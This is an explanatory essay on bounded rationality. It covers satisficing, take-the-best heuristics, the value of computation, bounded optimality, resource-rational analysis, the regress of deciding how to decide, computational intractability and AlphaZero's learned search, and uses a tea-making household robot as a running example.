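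People may leave out much of what does not matter by thinking first of possibilities that are both likely and good. They seem to do this even when nobody has asked them to choose anything. In 2020, Adam Bear and colleagues asked people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as hours spent watching television. The answers reflected both what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

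Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman argued in 2019 that people save effort by not considering unlikely or bad options. Morris and colleagues tested a possible mechanism in 2021, in nine experiments with nearly 4,000 participants. They found that actions that had been highly valuable in the past came to mind more easily, even when that value was irrelevant to the present choice. People then compared the few actions they had thought of by how well each suited the present situation.

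This mechanism saves effort, because remembering that something usually works is much easier than calculating whether it will work now. But it can miss good options in unusual situations. Someone planning dinner for a vegetarian might think of three favourite meat dishes, reject them all and never think of a lentil curry they have cooked only once.

### Paying for the filter

The abstractions that remove the most are the hardest to find. To merge states with the same best action and the same value, an agent must already know that action and value, which are what it was trying to work out. Abel writes in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that exact abstractions often require solving for optimal behaviour, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". The formula for simplifying mazes has the same problem. In slides for a talk, Jong and Stone make the broader claim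 that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies".

Tracing dependencies avoids this circularity because it uses only the model, not the solution, but it may keep facts that hardly matter. It also needs a designer or learning process to supply a model in which most facts depend on only a few others.

An agent that faces many similar problems can find an abstraction once and reuse it. The household robot would need five days to plan 20 steps with all 40 facts. If the solution shows that only eight facts matter for making tea, the robot can plan later tea rounds in less than a thousandth of a second. Walsh and colleagues go further and find abstractions on smaller problems. In their grid, an agent could solve a version with five colours and five counter values, learn that neither colour nor the counter matters, and ignore both in a version with 100 of each. They admit that the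 "daunting discovery times" are worthwhile only if the abstraction saves enough work later.

As a precaution, their method solves several sample problems and keeps any feature that mattered in at least one of them. It will still miss a feature that matters only in problems unlike the samples. A robot that had practised only in homes without children could conclude that who is visiting never matters, and leave the blue cup on the table on a Thursday.

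## How should an agent trade thinking against acting?

The household robot needs five days to plan 20 steps with all 40 facts, but its owner wants tea in five minutes. Even with a good abstraction, the robot must decide when to stop planning and act. Expected utility theory doesn't help with this decision, because it ranks actions without counting the time spent ranking them.

Theories of bounded rationality deal with agents that have limited time, memory and computing power. Herbert Simon started this line of work in the 1950s. The term itself dates from 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted his 1955 paper. The theories disagree about what to optimise and who should do it:

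| Theory | What is optimised | Over what | Who optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | nothing: the agent wants an option that is good enough | – | nobody |
| Fast and frugal heuristics | nothing directly: a rule is good if it predicts well | – | nobody, though experience shows which rules work |
| Type II rationality | expected utility minus the cost of thinking | computations | the agent |
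| Bounded optimality | expected utility of the agent's behaviour | programs its machine can run | the designer |
| Resource-rational analysis | expected utility minus the cost of mental effort | mental strategies | evolution and learning |
| Charging for computation | utility that depends on the answer and the work | algorithms | the agent |
| Information-theoretic account | expected utility minus the cost of departing from habit | probabilities of actions | nobody need do so explicitly |

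### Stopping at good enough

Simon proposed replacing the utility function with one that has only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The agent sets an aspiration level, looks at options until it finds one that reaches this level, and takes that option. Simon later called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

His example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Suppose offers come one at a time, each is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and waiting for an offer costs $200. The seller's results depend on the level:

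| Lowest acceptable price | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 2 | $17,500 | $17,100 |
| $18,000 | 5 | $19,000 | $18,000 |
| $19,500 | 20 | $19,750 | $15,750 |

The best level is $18,000, but the seller can calculate this only if they know the range of offers in advance. A seller who doesn't know it can adjust the level, raising it when good offers are easy to find and lowering it when they are not. A seller who starts at $25,000 and lowers the level by $1,000 after each rejected offer will turn away the first six buyers but will eventually sell.

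One objection is that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have to choose between them, because the seller has to accept or refuse the first offer before the second arrives. He also thought that two values could be a fair approximation when money beyond some point adds little utility.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. In two middle-game chess positions, Simon looked for a move that led to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play out of about 10²⁴.

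Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent can recognise a satisfactory option without looking at any others, so several processors can inspect options separately. Like picking actions at random, satisficing is quick when good options are common, even if there are many options in total, and slow when good options are rare.

The theory does not specify what level an agent should start with. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers have calculated the best level for certain problems, but say that this work produced no general prescription for designing agents.

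### Rules that ignore information

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study fast and frugal heuristics, which are simple rules that use little information and little computation. The best known is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities has more people, and recognises both names. The rule works as follows:

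1. Rank the available cues by how often they have pointed to the larger city when they distinguished between two cities. Being the national capital comes first, then hosting trade fairs, then having a team in the top football league.
2. Look up the first cue for both cities.
3. If only one city has it, choose that city and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if the cues run out.

If neither city is the capital and only the first hosts trade fairs, the rule picks the first without checking further, even if the second has a football team, a university and a state parliament.

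Take-the-best can save effort and still predict new cases more accurately than a method that uses every cue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together, on 20 problems such as predicting house prices and school dropout rates. On the cases used to fit the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. Take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for regression.

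Regression did worse on new cases because it has to estimate a weight for every cue. With few examples, these weights partly reflect accidents of the sample. Take-the-best estimates only the order of the cues and which way each one points, so it is less prone to fitting those accidents.

Even an agent that knows the true weights sometimes loses nothing by ignoring the other cues. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and can never outweigh the first. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 3, the last three add up to 9 and can outweigh the first, so take-the-best will make mistakes that a weighted sum avoids. Take-the-best's advantage also tends to shrink as the number of examples grows.

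Ortega and colleagues describe the heuristics approach as replacing general principles of optimality with a collection of simple rules. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can predict well without optimising. They are less useful to a robot's designer who must choose a rule for a new situation, where nobody has yet compared the alternatives.

### The value of a computation

A different approach treats thinking as an action with its own drawbacks and benefits. In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good and the decision analyst James Matheson independently suggested choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision. Good later used "type II rationality" to mean maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs", which type I rationality ignores.

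Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a method in 1991. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain it with the example of a chief executive who is about to close some factories and could first spend a week running a simulation. For a computation that leads straight to a decision, the net value is

V(S) = [U(action chosen after S) − U(current favourite)] − TC(|S|)

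where S is the computation, |S| is how long it takes and TC is the cost of that delay. The executive doesn't know in advance what the simulation will show, so this has to be an expected value. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive one, and then carries out its current favourite action.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) analyses a simple case that we can apply to the robot. Delivering hot tea has a utility of 1, and failing has a utility of 0. The usual route works half the time, so its expected utility is 0.5. The robot knows nothing about a new route, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which also gives an expected utility of 0.5. It can simulate the new route before setting off.

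If one simulation succeeds, the estimated success rate of the new route rises to 2/3 and the robot should take it. If the simulation fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the robot should take the usual route. Simulating once therefore gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 7/12, a gain of 1/12, or about 0.083. The robot should run the simulation if the delay reduces utility by 0.05, but set off at once if the delay reduces it by 0.1.

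This calculation is quick because it assumes that the robot will perform at most one more computation. Computer scientists call such an estimate myopic, and it can be wrong. Suppose each simulation lowers the robot's utility by only 0.005 and the first has succeeded. One more simulation is worthless by itself, because even a failure would only bring the new route's estimate down to 1/2, level with the usual route. So a myopic robot stops. But if the next two simulations both fail, the estimate falls to 2/5 and the robot should switch to the usual route, which gains 0.1. The chance of this is 1/6, so being willing to run two more simulations is worth about 0.017. Running them lowers utility by less than 0.007 on average, since the robot can skip the second of the two if the first succeeds. The robot should therefore continue.

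Hay and colleagues proved that the myopic rule may stop thinking too early, but never continues when the best possible rule would stop. They also proved that in a case like the robot's, the best rule never runs more than 0.25/c − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost per simulation. That is at most 22 simulations if c is 0.01, and none if c is 0.1.

In some other cases there is no such limit. Suppose the robot knows that the new route works either one third or two thirds of the time. If each simulation lowers its utility by 0.005, it should continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but in fewer than one case in 1,000 the robot will still be undecided after 18. It will then have lost 0.09 by simulating, although knowing the true success rate from the start would have gained it only 0.083. It should still continue, because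 it can't recover that loss and it faces the same choice as at the start.

The myopic assumption works better in practice than these examples might suggest. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald called it untenable in general, but used it in a program that plays the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them.

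Hay and colleagues also explain why a method for choosing real actions can be bad for choosing computations. Many Go programs used bandit algorithms to decide which moves to simulate. These algorithms are designed for problems in which a gambler learns about slot machines by playing them. The gambler loses money on bad machines, so the algorithms avoid options that look bad. But simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and may be more informative. Bandit algorithms also have no rule for when to stop simulating and make a move. The rules Hay and colleagues derived did better in Go than the bandit method they tested.

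*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a more general formulation that treats thinking as a Markov decision process. The states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are computations plus the option to stop. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and continues optimally, minus the total penalty for all the computations this involves. This removes the myopic error but gives the agent a second planning problem, which Russell and Subramanian note is often harder than the original.

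The question now matters in practice for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2024 Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues trained models with a reward based on the value of computation, which penalised reasoning that did not make the right answer more likely. The models wrote 20–37% less text and did about as well on the tests. Developers can also set the trade-off by hand. In 2025, for instance, Google let them limit how much text its Gemini 2.5 Flash model could use for reasoning.

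### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian argued in 1995 that both types of rationality optimise the wrong thing. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. An agent that works out the ideal amount of thinking for each move also needs time for that calculation. A designer can choose the program that produces both the actions and the computations.

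They called an agent bounded optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

Here M is the agent's machine, L_M is the set of programs that M can run, E is the range of environments the agent might face, and V is the expected utility when M runs program l in those environments. V includes any utility the agent loses by thinking for too long.

For any machine, some program meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, though nobody knows which. The designer has to look for it and can do so before the first game, so the agent only has to run it. The definition doesn't require the program to contain a utility function, calculate expected utilities or reason about its own reasoning. It might do so if that produced the best results, or it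 might be a list of rules.

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a mail-sorting machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine can run several neural networks, the slower ones being more accurate, and it has to act when the next letter arrives. If it knew exactly when the next letter would arrive, the best program would be to run the most accurate network that finishes in time. When the arrival time is uncertain, it can be better to run several networks in sequence.

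Suppose a letter-sorting machine can read each letter with either a quick network, which takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, or a slow one, which takes 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If it arrives before the machine has read the current letter, the current letter goes in the reject bin. A correctly sorted letter has a utility of 1, and a rejected letter has a utility of 0.

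| Program | Nothing finished | Quick answer only | Slow answer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick network | 10% | 90% | – | 0.54 |
| Slow network | 40% | – | 60% | 0.54 |
| Quick, then slow | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.69 |

The designer can find the best sequence with a method similar to value iteration. In simulations with 40 networks and a letter arriving every 10 seconds on average, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

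The loss is also limited if the networks have to be learned from examples. Russell and Subramanian proved that if each network is within ε of the best one with its running time, and its estimated accuracy is within δ of its true accuracy, the resulting program is very likely to be within ε + 2δ of the best.

The mail sorter is an easy case, because what the machine does with one letter has no effect on the next. The researchers conceded that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs. They therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

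V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

for every other program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀. V* is the program's worst result in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the designer could make up for the program's faults by buying a faster computer. This is useful if k is 4 but not if k is a trillion.

A designer can meet this standard without knowing how much time the agent will have. The agent runs a good program for a one-second deadline, then one for two seconds, then four, then eight, and gives the best answer it has when time runs out. Suppose it has five seconds. The eight-second program is at least as good as any program designed for five seconds. Running all four programs takes 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The same factor of four works for longer deadlines.

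### Bounded optimality as psychology

Psychologists have used the same idea to explain how people think. In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the method, which they call resource-rational analysis. The researcher first identifies the problem that a mental ability solves, then specifies which strategies the brain could use and how much time and effort each takes. The researcher then works out which strategy has the highest expected utility after a deduction for time and effort, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions about the strategies or the time and effort they take, and tries again. The study of simplified mazes by Ho and colleagues applies this method.

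In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues argued that it can be best for people to imagine only one possible outcome before they decide. Suppose someone makes a long series of choices between two options. Each choice takes 10 seconds to carry out. Imagining an outcome takes 1 second and points to the better option 70% of the time.

| Outcomes imagined | Right choices | Seconds per choice | Right choices per minute |
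|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 11 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 13 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 84% | 15 | 3.3 |

Someone who considers only one outcome per choice gets a larger share of choices wrong than someone who considers five, but gets more right in an hour because they decide faster. A psychologist who ignored the time taken would call the faster person careless.

Evolution and experience are supposed to have found the best strategy, or something near it, for the people in these experiments, so they don't have to work it out themselves. This is plausible for choices people have made thousands of times, but less so for unfamiliar ones. Researchers may also explain any behaviour by adjusting the costs afterwards. The explanation is more convincing if they have measured the costs separately, or if the same costs predict behaviour in a new task.

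### Paying for computation

Economists usually put costs into the utility function, and computation can be counted there too. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman let the agent choose an algorithm instead of an action. The agent's utility depends on both the algorithm's answer and its complexity, which can stand for running time, memory or the difficulty of thinking of the algorithm.

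In their example, an agent has to say whether a number is prime. A right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but taking more than about a million steps subtracts 10, so a late right answer is worth 0. Suppose the agent has an algorithm that is always right. If the agent thinks the algorithm has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time, running it has an expected utility of 2/3 × 10 ≈ 6.7, so the agent should try. If the chance is only 5%, the expected utility is 0.5, so the agent should pass.

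The agent must be allowed to be unsure of mathematical facts that Savage's agent would know without calculating, such as whether 91 is prime. Halpern and colleagues therefore include states in which 91 is prime, although no such state is possible because 91 is 7 × 13.

Apparent biases can be rational when an agent's utility includes a penalty for computation. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a coin is lying heads or tails, using reports that are each right 70% of the time. A right guess has a utility of 1, and reading each report subtracts 0.02. An agent that reads five reports and goes with the majority is right 84% of the time. Two more reports would raise this to 87%, which adds less utility than the 0.04 lost by reading them. So the agent should stop after five, even if the next hundred reports would all contradict its guess. Psychologists have found a similar bias in people, who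 give too much weight to early evidence. Halpern and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how two people with slightly different opinions can disagree more after being given the same evidence, because they stop reading at different points.

These explanations show only that a bias could be a sensible response to the time and effort that thinking takes. People might also ignore later evidence because they dislike being wrong.

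The theory also gives a value to information that ordinary decision theory treats as worthless. Suppose a secret number is in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination, and somebody offers to tell the agent the first 20 digits. This would not change the agent's beliefs about the secret number, so the usual calculation gives it no value. But it would cut the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million.

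### The cost of departing from habit

Ortega and Braun measure the cost of thinking in information. Their agent starts with habits, which give each action a a probability p₀(a). Thinking changes these to new probabilities p(a), and the further they move, the more it costs. The agent maximises

Σₐ p(a) U(a) − (1/b) Σₐ p(a) log[p(a)/p₀(a)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its habits, and b is higher when thinking takes fewer resources. Ortega and Braun justify this penalty by analogy with physics, where compressing a gas particle's container narrows down the particle's location and takes work in proportion to the information gained.

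The best probabilities are

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(b U(a))

Suppose an agent's habits make two actions equally likely, and the actions have utilities of 1 and 0. At b = 1, the weights are e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, so the agent chooses the better action with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. At b = 5, the probability is 0.99. At b = 0 the agent follows its habits, and as b grows without limit it approaches a perfect maximiser.

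At b = 1, the agent does better if it sometimes chooses the worse action. Always choosing the better one gives a utility of 1, but subtracting an information penalty of 0.69 leaves 0.31. Choosing it 73% of the time gives a utility of 0.73 and a penalty of only 0.11, which leaves 0.62. Habits can also outweigh utility. If the agent used to choose the worse action 90% of the time, it now chooses the better one only 23% of the time at b = 1, though this rises to 94% at b = 5.

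An agent can produce these probabilities without calculating them. Ortega and colleagues describe a form of satisficing in which the agent thinks of an action at random, according to its habits, then randomly accepts or rejects it, with a higher chance of accepting better actions. In the example with equal habits and b = 1, it always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one 37% of the time (e⁻¹), which gives the same 0.73. The agent has to search longer when b is higher.

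Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the theory on 30 people. Each puzzle was a logical formula with three variables, disguised as a pattern of black and white circles, and only one of the eight possible answers was right. Participants practised on four puzzles with 10 seconds for each attempt. In the test they had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance which.

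With less time, people fell back on the answers they tended to give across all the puzzles, especially the one that had most often been right. The theory predicts this, because an agent with a low b relies more on its habits. The fitted value of b rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the available time. The model's predictions had an average error of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a version without habits.

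The small error is less impressive because the researchers fitted a separate utility for each of the eight answers to each puzzle. But both versions of the model had this freedom, so the difference between them is reasonable evidence that habits matter. The experiment is weaker evidence about how people solve new problems, because participants saw the same few puzzles hundreds of times and could have memorised the answers. On a fifth puzzle, which they had not practised, the fitted utilities differed less between answers and varied more from person to person.

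## Do theories of bounded rationality only move the difficulty?

An agent that cannot find the best action may not be able to find the best way of deciding either. Choosing how long to think, or which rule of thumb to use, is also a decision problem, and it may be as hard as the original one.

### Deciding how to decide

In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk writes P for an ordinary problem of choosing the best action, and F for the operation of adding the effort of solving a problem to the problem itself. F(P) is then the problem of deciding how much effort to spend on P. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which leads to F(F(P)), F(F(F(P))) and so on without end. Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

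Suppose the household robot's first plan for making tea is 16 units of utility worse than the best plan. Each minute of planning halves this shortfall but loses 1 unit because the tea is late.

| Minutes of planning | Shortfall of the plan | Loss from delay | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

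The robot loses least, 5 units, if it plans for three or four minutes. If it always plans for two, it loses 6. If it first needs two minutes to work out the best planning time, it loses 7 in total, which is worse than following the fixed rule. But to know this in advance, it would have to compare the two methods, which also takes time.

Conlisk asks why an agent that cannot optimise P should be able to optimise F(P), which is often more complicated. He still suggests that economists study these two problems and neglect the rest, but admits this may be only a convenient compromise.

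### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to show that the regress can end. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a second prize, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent has all the information it needs to work out which prize is better, but still doesn't know. It could test the number on a computer, but may not know whether the computer can do it. It could buy a book of algorithms, but may not know whether the book will help. Each option brings new uncertainty, which the agent may have further options for resolving.

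Lipman asked whether a list of options can already include every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. Such a list is a fixed point, because trying to extend it leaves it unchanged. Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever does not generally reach one, because a procedure might use one computation from each level in turn and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore combined all these levels and started adding options again. He proved that this process always reaches a fixed point if it continues for long enough.

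The proof assumes that adding options does not change how the agent sees the old ones. It also limits how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on, though the limit may be infinite.

Lipman argues that once the list is complete, we must assume that the agent chooses whatever seems best to it. Economists can then consistently describe an agent as both limited and optimal. This result is less useful to the agent, because the economist who builds the model goes through the levels, and the proof does not show how to construct the final list. Lipman also takes as given how good each option seems to the agent before it has calculated anything, so an agent with a groundless but firm hunch that the number is prime counts as optimal when it takes the $100.

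In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin also studied the regress. According to Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), Mongin found that a solution exists only if deliberation leads to the same action whatever the world is like. If it does, the agent has no reason to deliberate.

### Ways to stop

An agent can stop the regress by following a rule it has not deliberated about, such as always planning for two minutes. The economist Leif Johansen wrote in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds". Some philosophers have suggested satisficing for this purpose. Thorstad objects that a satisficer needs an aspiration level and may have to deliberate about where to set it. A built-in level would avoid that deliberation, but it might be a bad level.

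An estimate that takes little computation can do better than a fixed rule. Russell and Wefald's Othello program, for example, estimated the value of one more computation without first evaluating whether the estimate was worth making. If the tea robot uses one second per minute of planning for such estimates and stops after four minutes, the estimates add only 0.07 units to its loss, for a total of 5.07 instead of 6.

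People may use feelings in a similar way. Thorstad cites research suggesting that people control their thinking largely by attending to feelings that arise as they think, such as uncertainty. He discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their answer is irrational, but Thorstad thinks their policy of usually trusting a first thought may be rational, because checking every one would take too much effort.

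He therefore judges each action, each way of deliberating and each way of choosing how to deliberate by its own expected utility. An agent does not need to solve the whole series of problems at once, and the rational response to a twelfth-level problem may be to do nothing about it.

The rule can also come from a designer, from learning or from evolution. A robot that makes tea every day could plan for two minutes one week and three the next, then keep whichever gives better results. Conlisk points out that this works only under "delicate" conditions. The agent must face a long series of problems for which the same amount of deliberation is best, and it must settle on that amount. The method doesn't help a robot that has to plan only one wedding, because it has no series of similar problems to learn from.

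### Finding good rules can be hard too

Leaving the choice of rules to designers or evolution ends the regress for the agent, but designers or evolution must still find the rules. Suppose a robot has room for ten rules, and its designer must choose them from a library of 100, each of which handles some of the 200 situations the robot might face. There are about 17 trillion sets of ten, so testing them all at one per second would take about 550,000 years. Deciding whether any set of ten handles every situation is another case of set cover, which is NP-complete.

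*Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) proves that a similar difficulty affects the theory that people have a toolbox of fast and frugal heuristics. Each heuristic is easy to use, but finding a toolbox that suits the environment is NP-hard, even if the toolbox only has to be adequate.

The result applies to evolution as well as to engineers. If a computer can simulate natural selection efficiently, and if even programs that use chance can't solve NP-hard problems quickly, then natural selection can't quickly solve every case of the problem. Long periods and large populations help less than we might expect. If 10⁴⁰ organisms each tried a different combination of yes/no traits, they could cover every combination of only about 130 traits.

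In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) extend this criticism to resource-rational analysis and to massive modularity, the theory that the mind consists of many specialised systems. Both theories explain how thinking can be tractable partly by assuming that evolution supplied the right strategies or systems. Rich and colleagues argue that this only moves the intractability to evolution.

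The best reply is that evolution does not have to succeed in every possible environment. Most species die out, and the survivors live where their rules happen to work. A simple search may also do fairly well. In the example with 100 rules, the designer could repeatedly add the rule that handles the most remaining situations. If some set of ten rules handles all 200 situations, the ten rules chosen this way will handle at least 130. But a real toolbox also needs a way to choose the right rule in each situation, which this example leaves out.

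### Heuristics as explanations

When psychologists find that a task they think people perform is NP-hard, they often conclude that people use a heuristic. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (2010) that adding the heuristic makes the explanation inconsistent. Suppose a theory holds that people find the shortest route around several shops by always walking to the nearest unvisited shop. If the shortest route is 900 metres and the nearest-shop rule gives a route of 1,100, the theory predicts both distances. If people walk 1,100 metres, they are not finding the shortest route, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

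Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the claim that the heuristic makes very few mistakes. They prove that, if P differs from NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers for those inputs in a table. A program that checked the table first and used the heuristic for everything else would solve the problem exactly in polynomial time, which would contradict the assumption that P differs from NP.

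Failing on infinitely many inputs is less damaging than it sounds, because even a heuristic that fails on only one input in a million at every size does so. The proof does not show how often people would meet the inputs on which a heuristic fails. The charge of inconsistency is stronger, but a psychologist can avoid it by claiming only that people find fairly short routes, rather than the shortest ones. The charge does not apply to a robot's designer who wanted only fairly short routes.

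Claiming that people only behave as if they found the shortest route does not help, because whatever they do in their heads still has to produce the right answers in time. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) argue in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* that such explanations must be tractable too.

For some tasks, even a fairly good answer is hard to find. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij made this point about theories that people reason by Bayesian inference, citing proofs that even approximate inference over arbitrary networks of facts is intractable unless P equals NP. They accepted that brains might use approximation algorithms, but denied that this by itself explains how the brain gets its answers in time. Liu showed similarly that, in cases like the walker with the umbrella, it can be intractable to guarantee that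 an agent does even slightly better than it could by ignoring its signals.

### When the hard part stays small

Van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising the theory of what people compute until the task is tractable. One way is to look for features that make everyday problems easier than the worst cases. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity k if a program can solve it in time

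f(k) × nᶜ

where n is the size of the problem, c is a fixed number and f may grow as fast as it likes. The time can explode as k grows, but not as n grows with k fixed.

Suppose a robot looks after a storeroom with 1,000 products. Some pairs, such as bleach and bread, must not be in the room together. The robot must work out whether removing at most ten products would break up every such pair. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten to try, and the general problem, in which the limit on removals can be any number, is NP-complete.

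A much faster program starts by finding any unsuitable pair still in the room. One of the two products has to go, so the program tries removing each in turn, then does the same with the next unsuitable pair. After ten removals it has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Even if it checks all 500,000 or so pairs at every stage, the total is only about a billion checks, which take about a second. With 2,000 products it would need four seconds. But if the robot could remove 50 products instead of ten, the program might need 35,000 years.

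Similarly, exact inference in a Bayesian network is fast if each fact has few possible values and the network's connections are nearly tree-shaped. To explain how people think with results like these, psychologists have to show that the quantity that must be small for the computation to be fast is usually small in everyday life. They can also test whether people become slower or less accurate as it increases. If people do the storeroom task by the method above, for example, adding necessary removals should reduce their speed or accuracy much more than adding harmless products.

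### Where should the agent stop looking?

A tractable method can still lead an agent to consider the wrong facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor raised this objection against people who appeal to bounded rationality. Human limitations explain why people must stop considering facts at some point, but not how they determine which facts to consider and which to ignore.

Defenders of heuristics can reply that the line between the facts an agent considers and those it ignores only has to work well enough in the agent's actual environment. A robot that considers only facts about the kitchen will put the blue cup in a sensible place every day except Thursday, when the grandson visits. Its owner may accept this if cups are cheap to replace.

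This reply needs evidence that some easily checked sign, such as how recently an agent used a fact, predicts which facts it will need. The psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler found some evidence of this in 1991 when they studied the words in *New York Times* headlines. The longer it had been since a word last appeared, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and this probability fell in much the same way as people's memory for information they have not used. Forgetting may therefore keep the most useful information easy to retrieve.

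A stronger test would change the environment so that the sign no longer predicts what is useful. If people rely on that sign, they should start making the mistakes the theory predicts. Without such tests, a researcher can always decide which facts the theory counts as relevant after seeing which ones people considered.

Even good evidence of this kind would answer only part of Fodor's objection. Recency might usually bring the right facts to mind, but it would not lead Dennett's robot to check a light switch that somebody had just wired to the bomb. Fodor also wanted to know how people often cope with such cases, which success on average does not explain.

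### Procedures and standards

Some theories of bounded rationality give the agent a procedure to follow, while others give only a standard for judging the agent and leave someone else to find a procedure that meets it.

| Theory | Procedure or standard? | What somebody or something else must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | procedure | an aspiration level and an order of search |
| Take-the-best | procedure | the order of the cues, and when to use the rule |
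| Estimating the value of one more computation | procedure | a quick way to make the estimate |
| Accepting or rejecting actions that come to mind by habit | procedure | the habits, and how strict to be |
| Exact type II rationality | standard, except in small problems | a solution to the problem of what to compute |
| Charging for computation | standard | a way to find the best algorithm |
| Bounded optimality | standard | the program |
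| Resource-rational analysis | standard | the mental strategy |
| Lipman's fixed point | standard | how good each option seems to the agent |

The procedures that theories of bounded rationality propose are tractable only if each step is tractable. A satisficer that has to find a plan for turning on 40 switches may still search for a very long time before it finds one that is good enough.

A standard can be useful even if nobody can find the program that meets it. A designer can run two programs on the same 1,000 orders for tea and keep the one that does better, taking delays into account. A long search for a good program can be justified if the robot will then use it every day for years. But the comparison doesn't show how much better a third program might have been.

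## Do learned systems escape these limits?

A program can learn a filter for relevance from examples, so nobody has to design one by hand. An agent can then use the filter in every decision without repeating the learning. The learning may take an enormous amount of computation, but most of it happens before the agent has to act.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in this way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, examined 70 million. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72.

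AlphaZero needed so few positions because it used a trained neural network to judge them. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the expected result of the game. The program then simulates continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, lead to good positions and that it has not yet simulated many times. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves. Looking six moves ahead means comparing 729 million sequences, but if the network narrows each choice to three moves, there are only 729. The number of sequences still grows exponentially, reaching about 530,000 at 12 moves ahead.

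The network started with random weights and learned from games that AlphaZero played against itself. Training moved its estimates of each game's outcome closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to how often the search had tried each move. The network learned to predict what a search would find, so the next search could start from better predictions.

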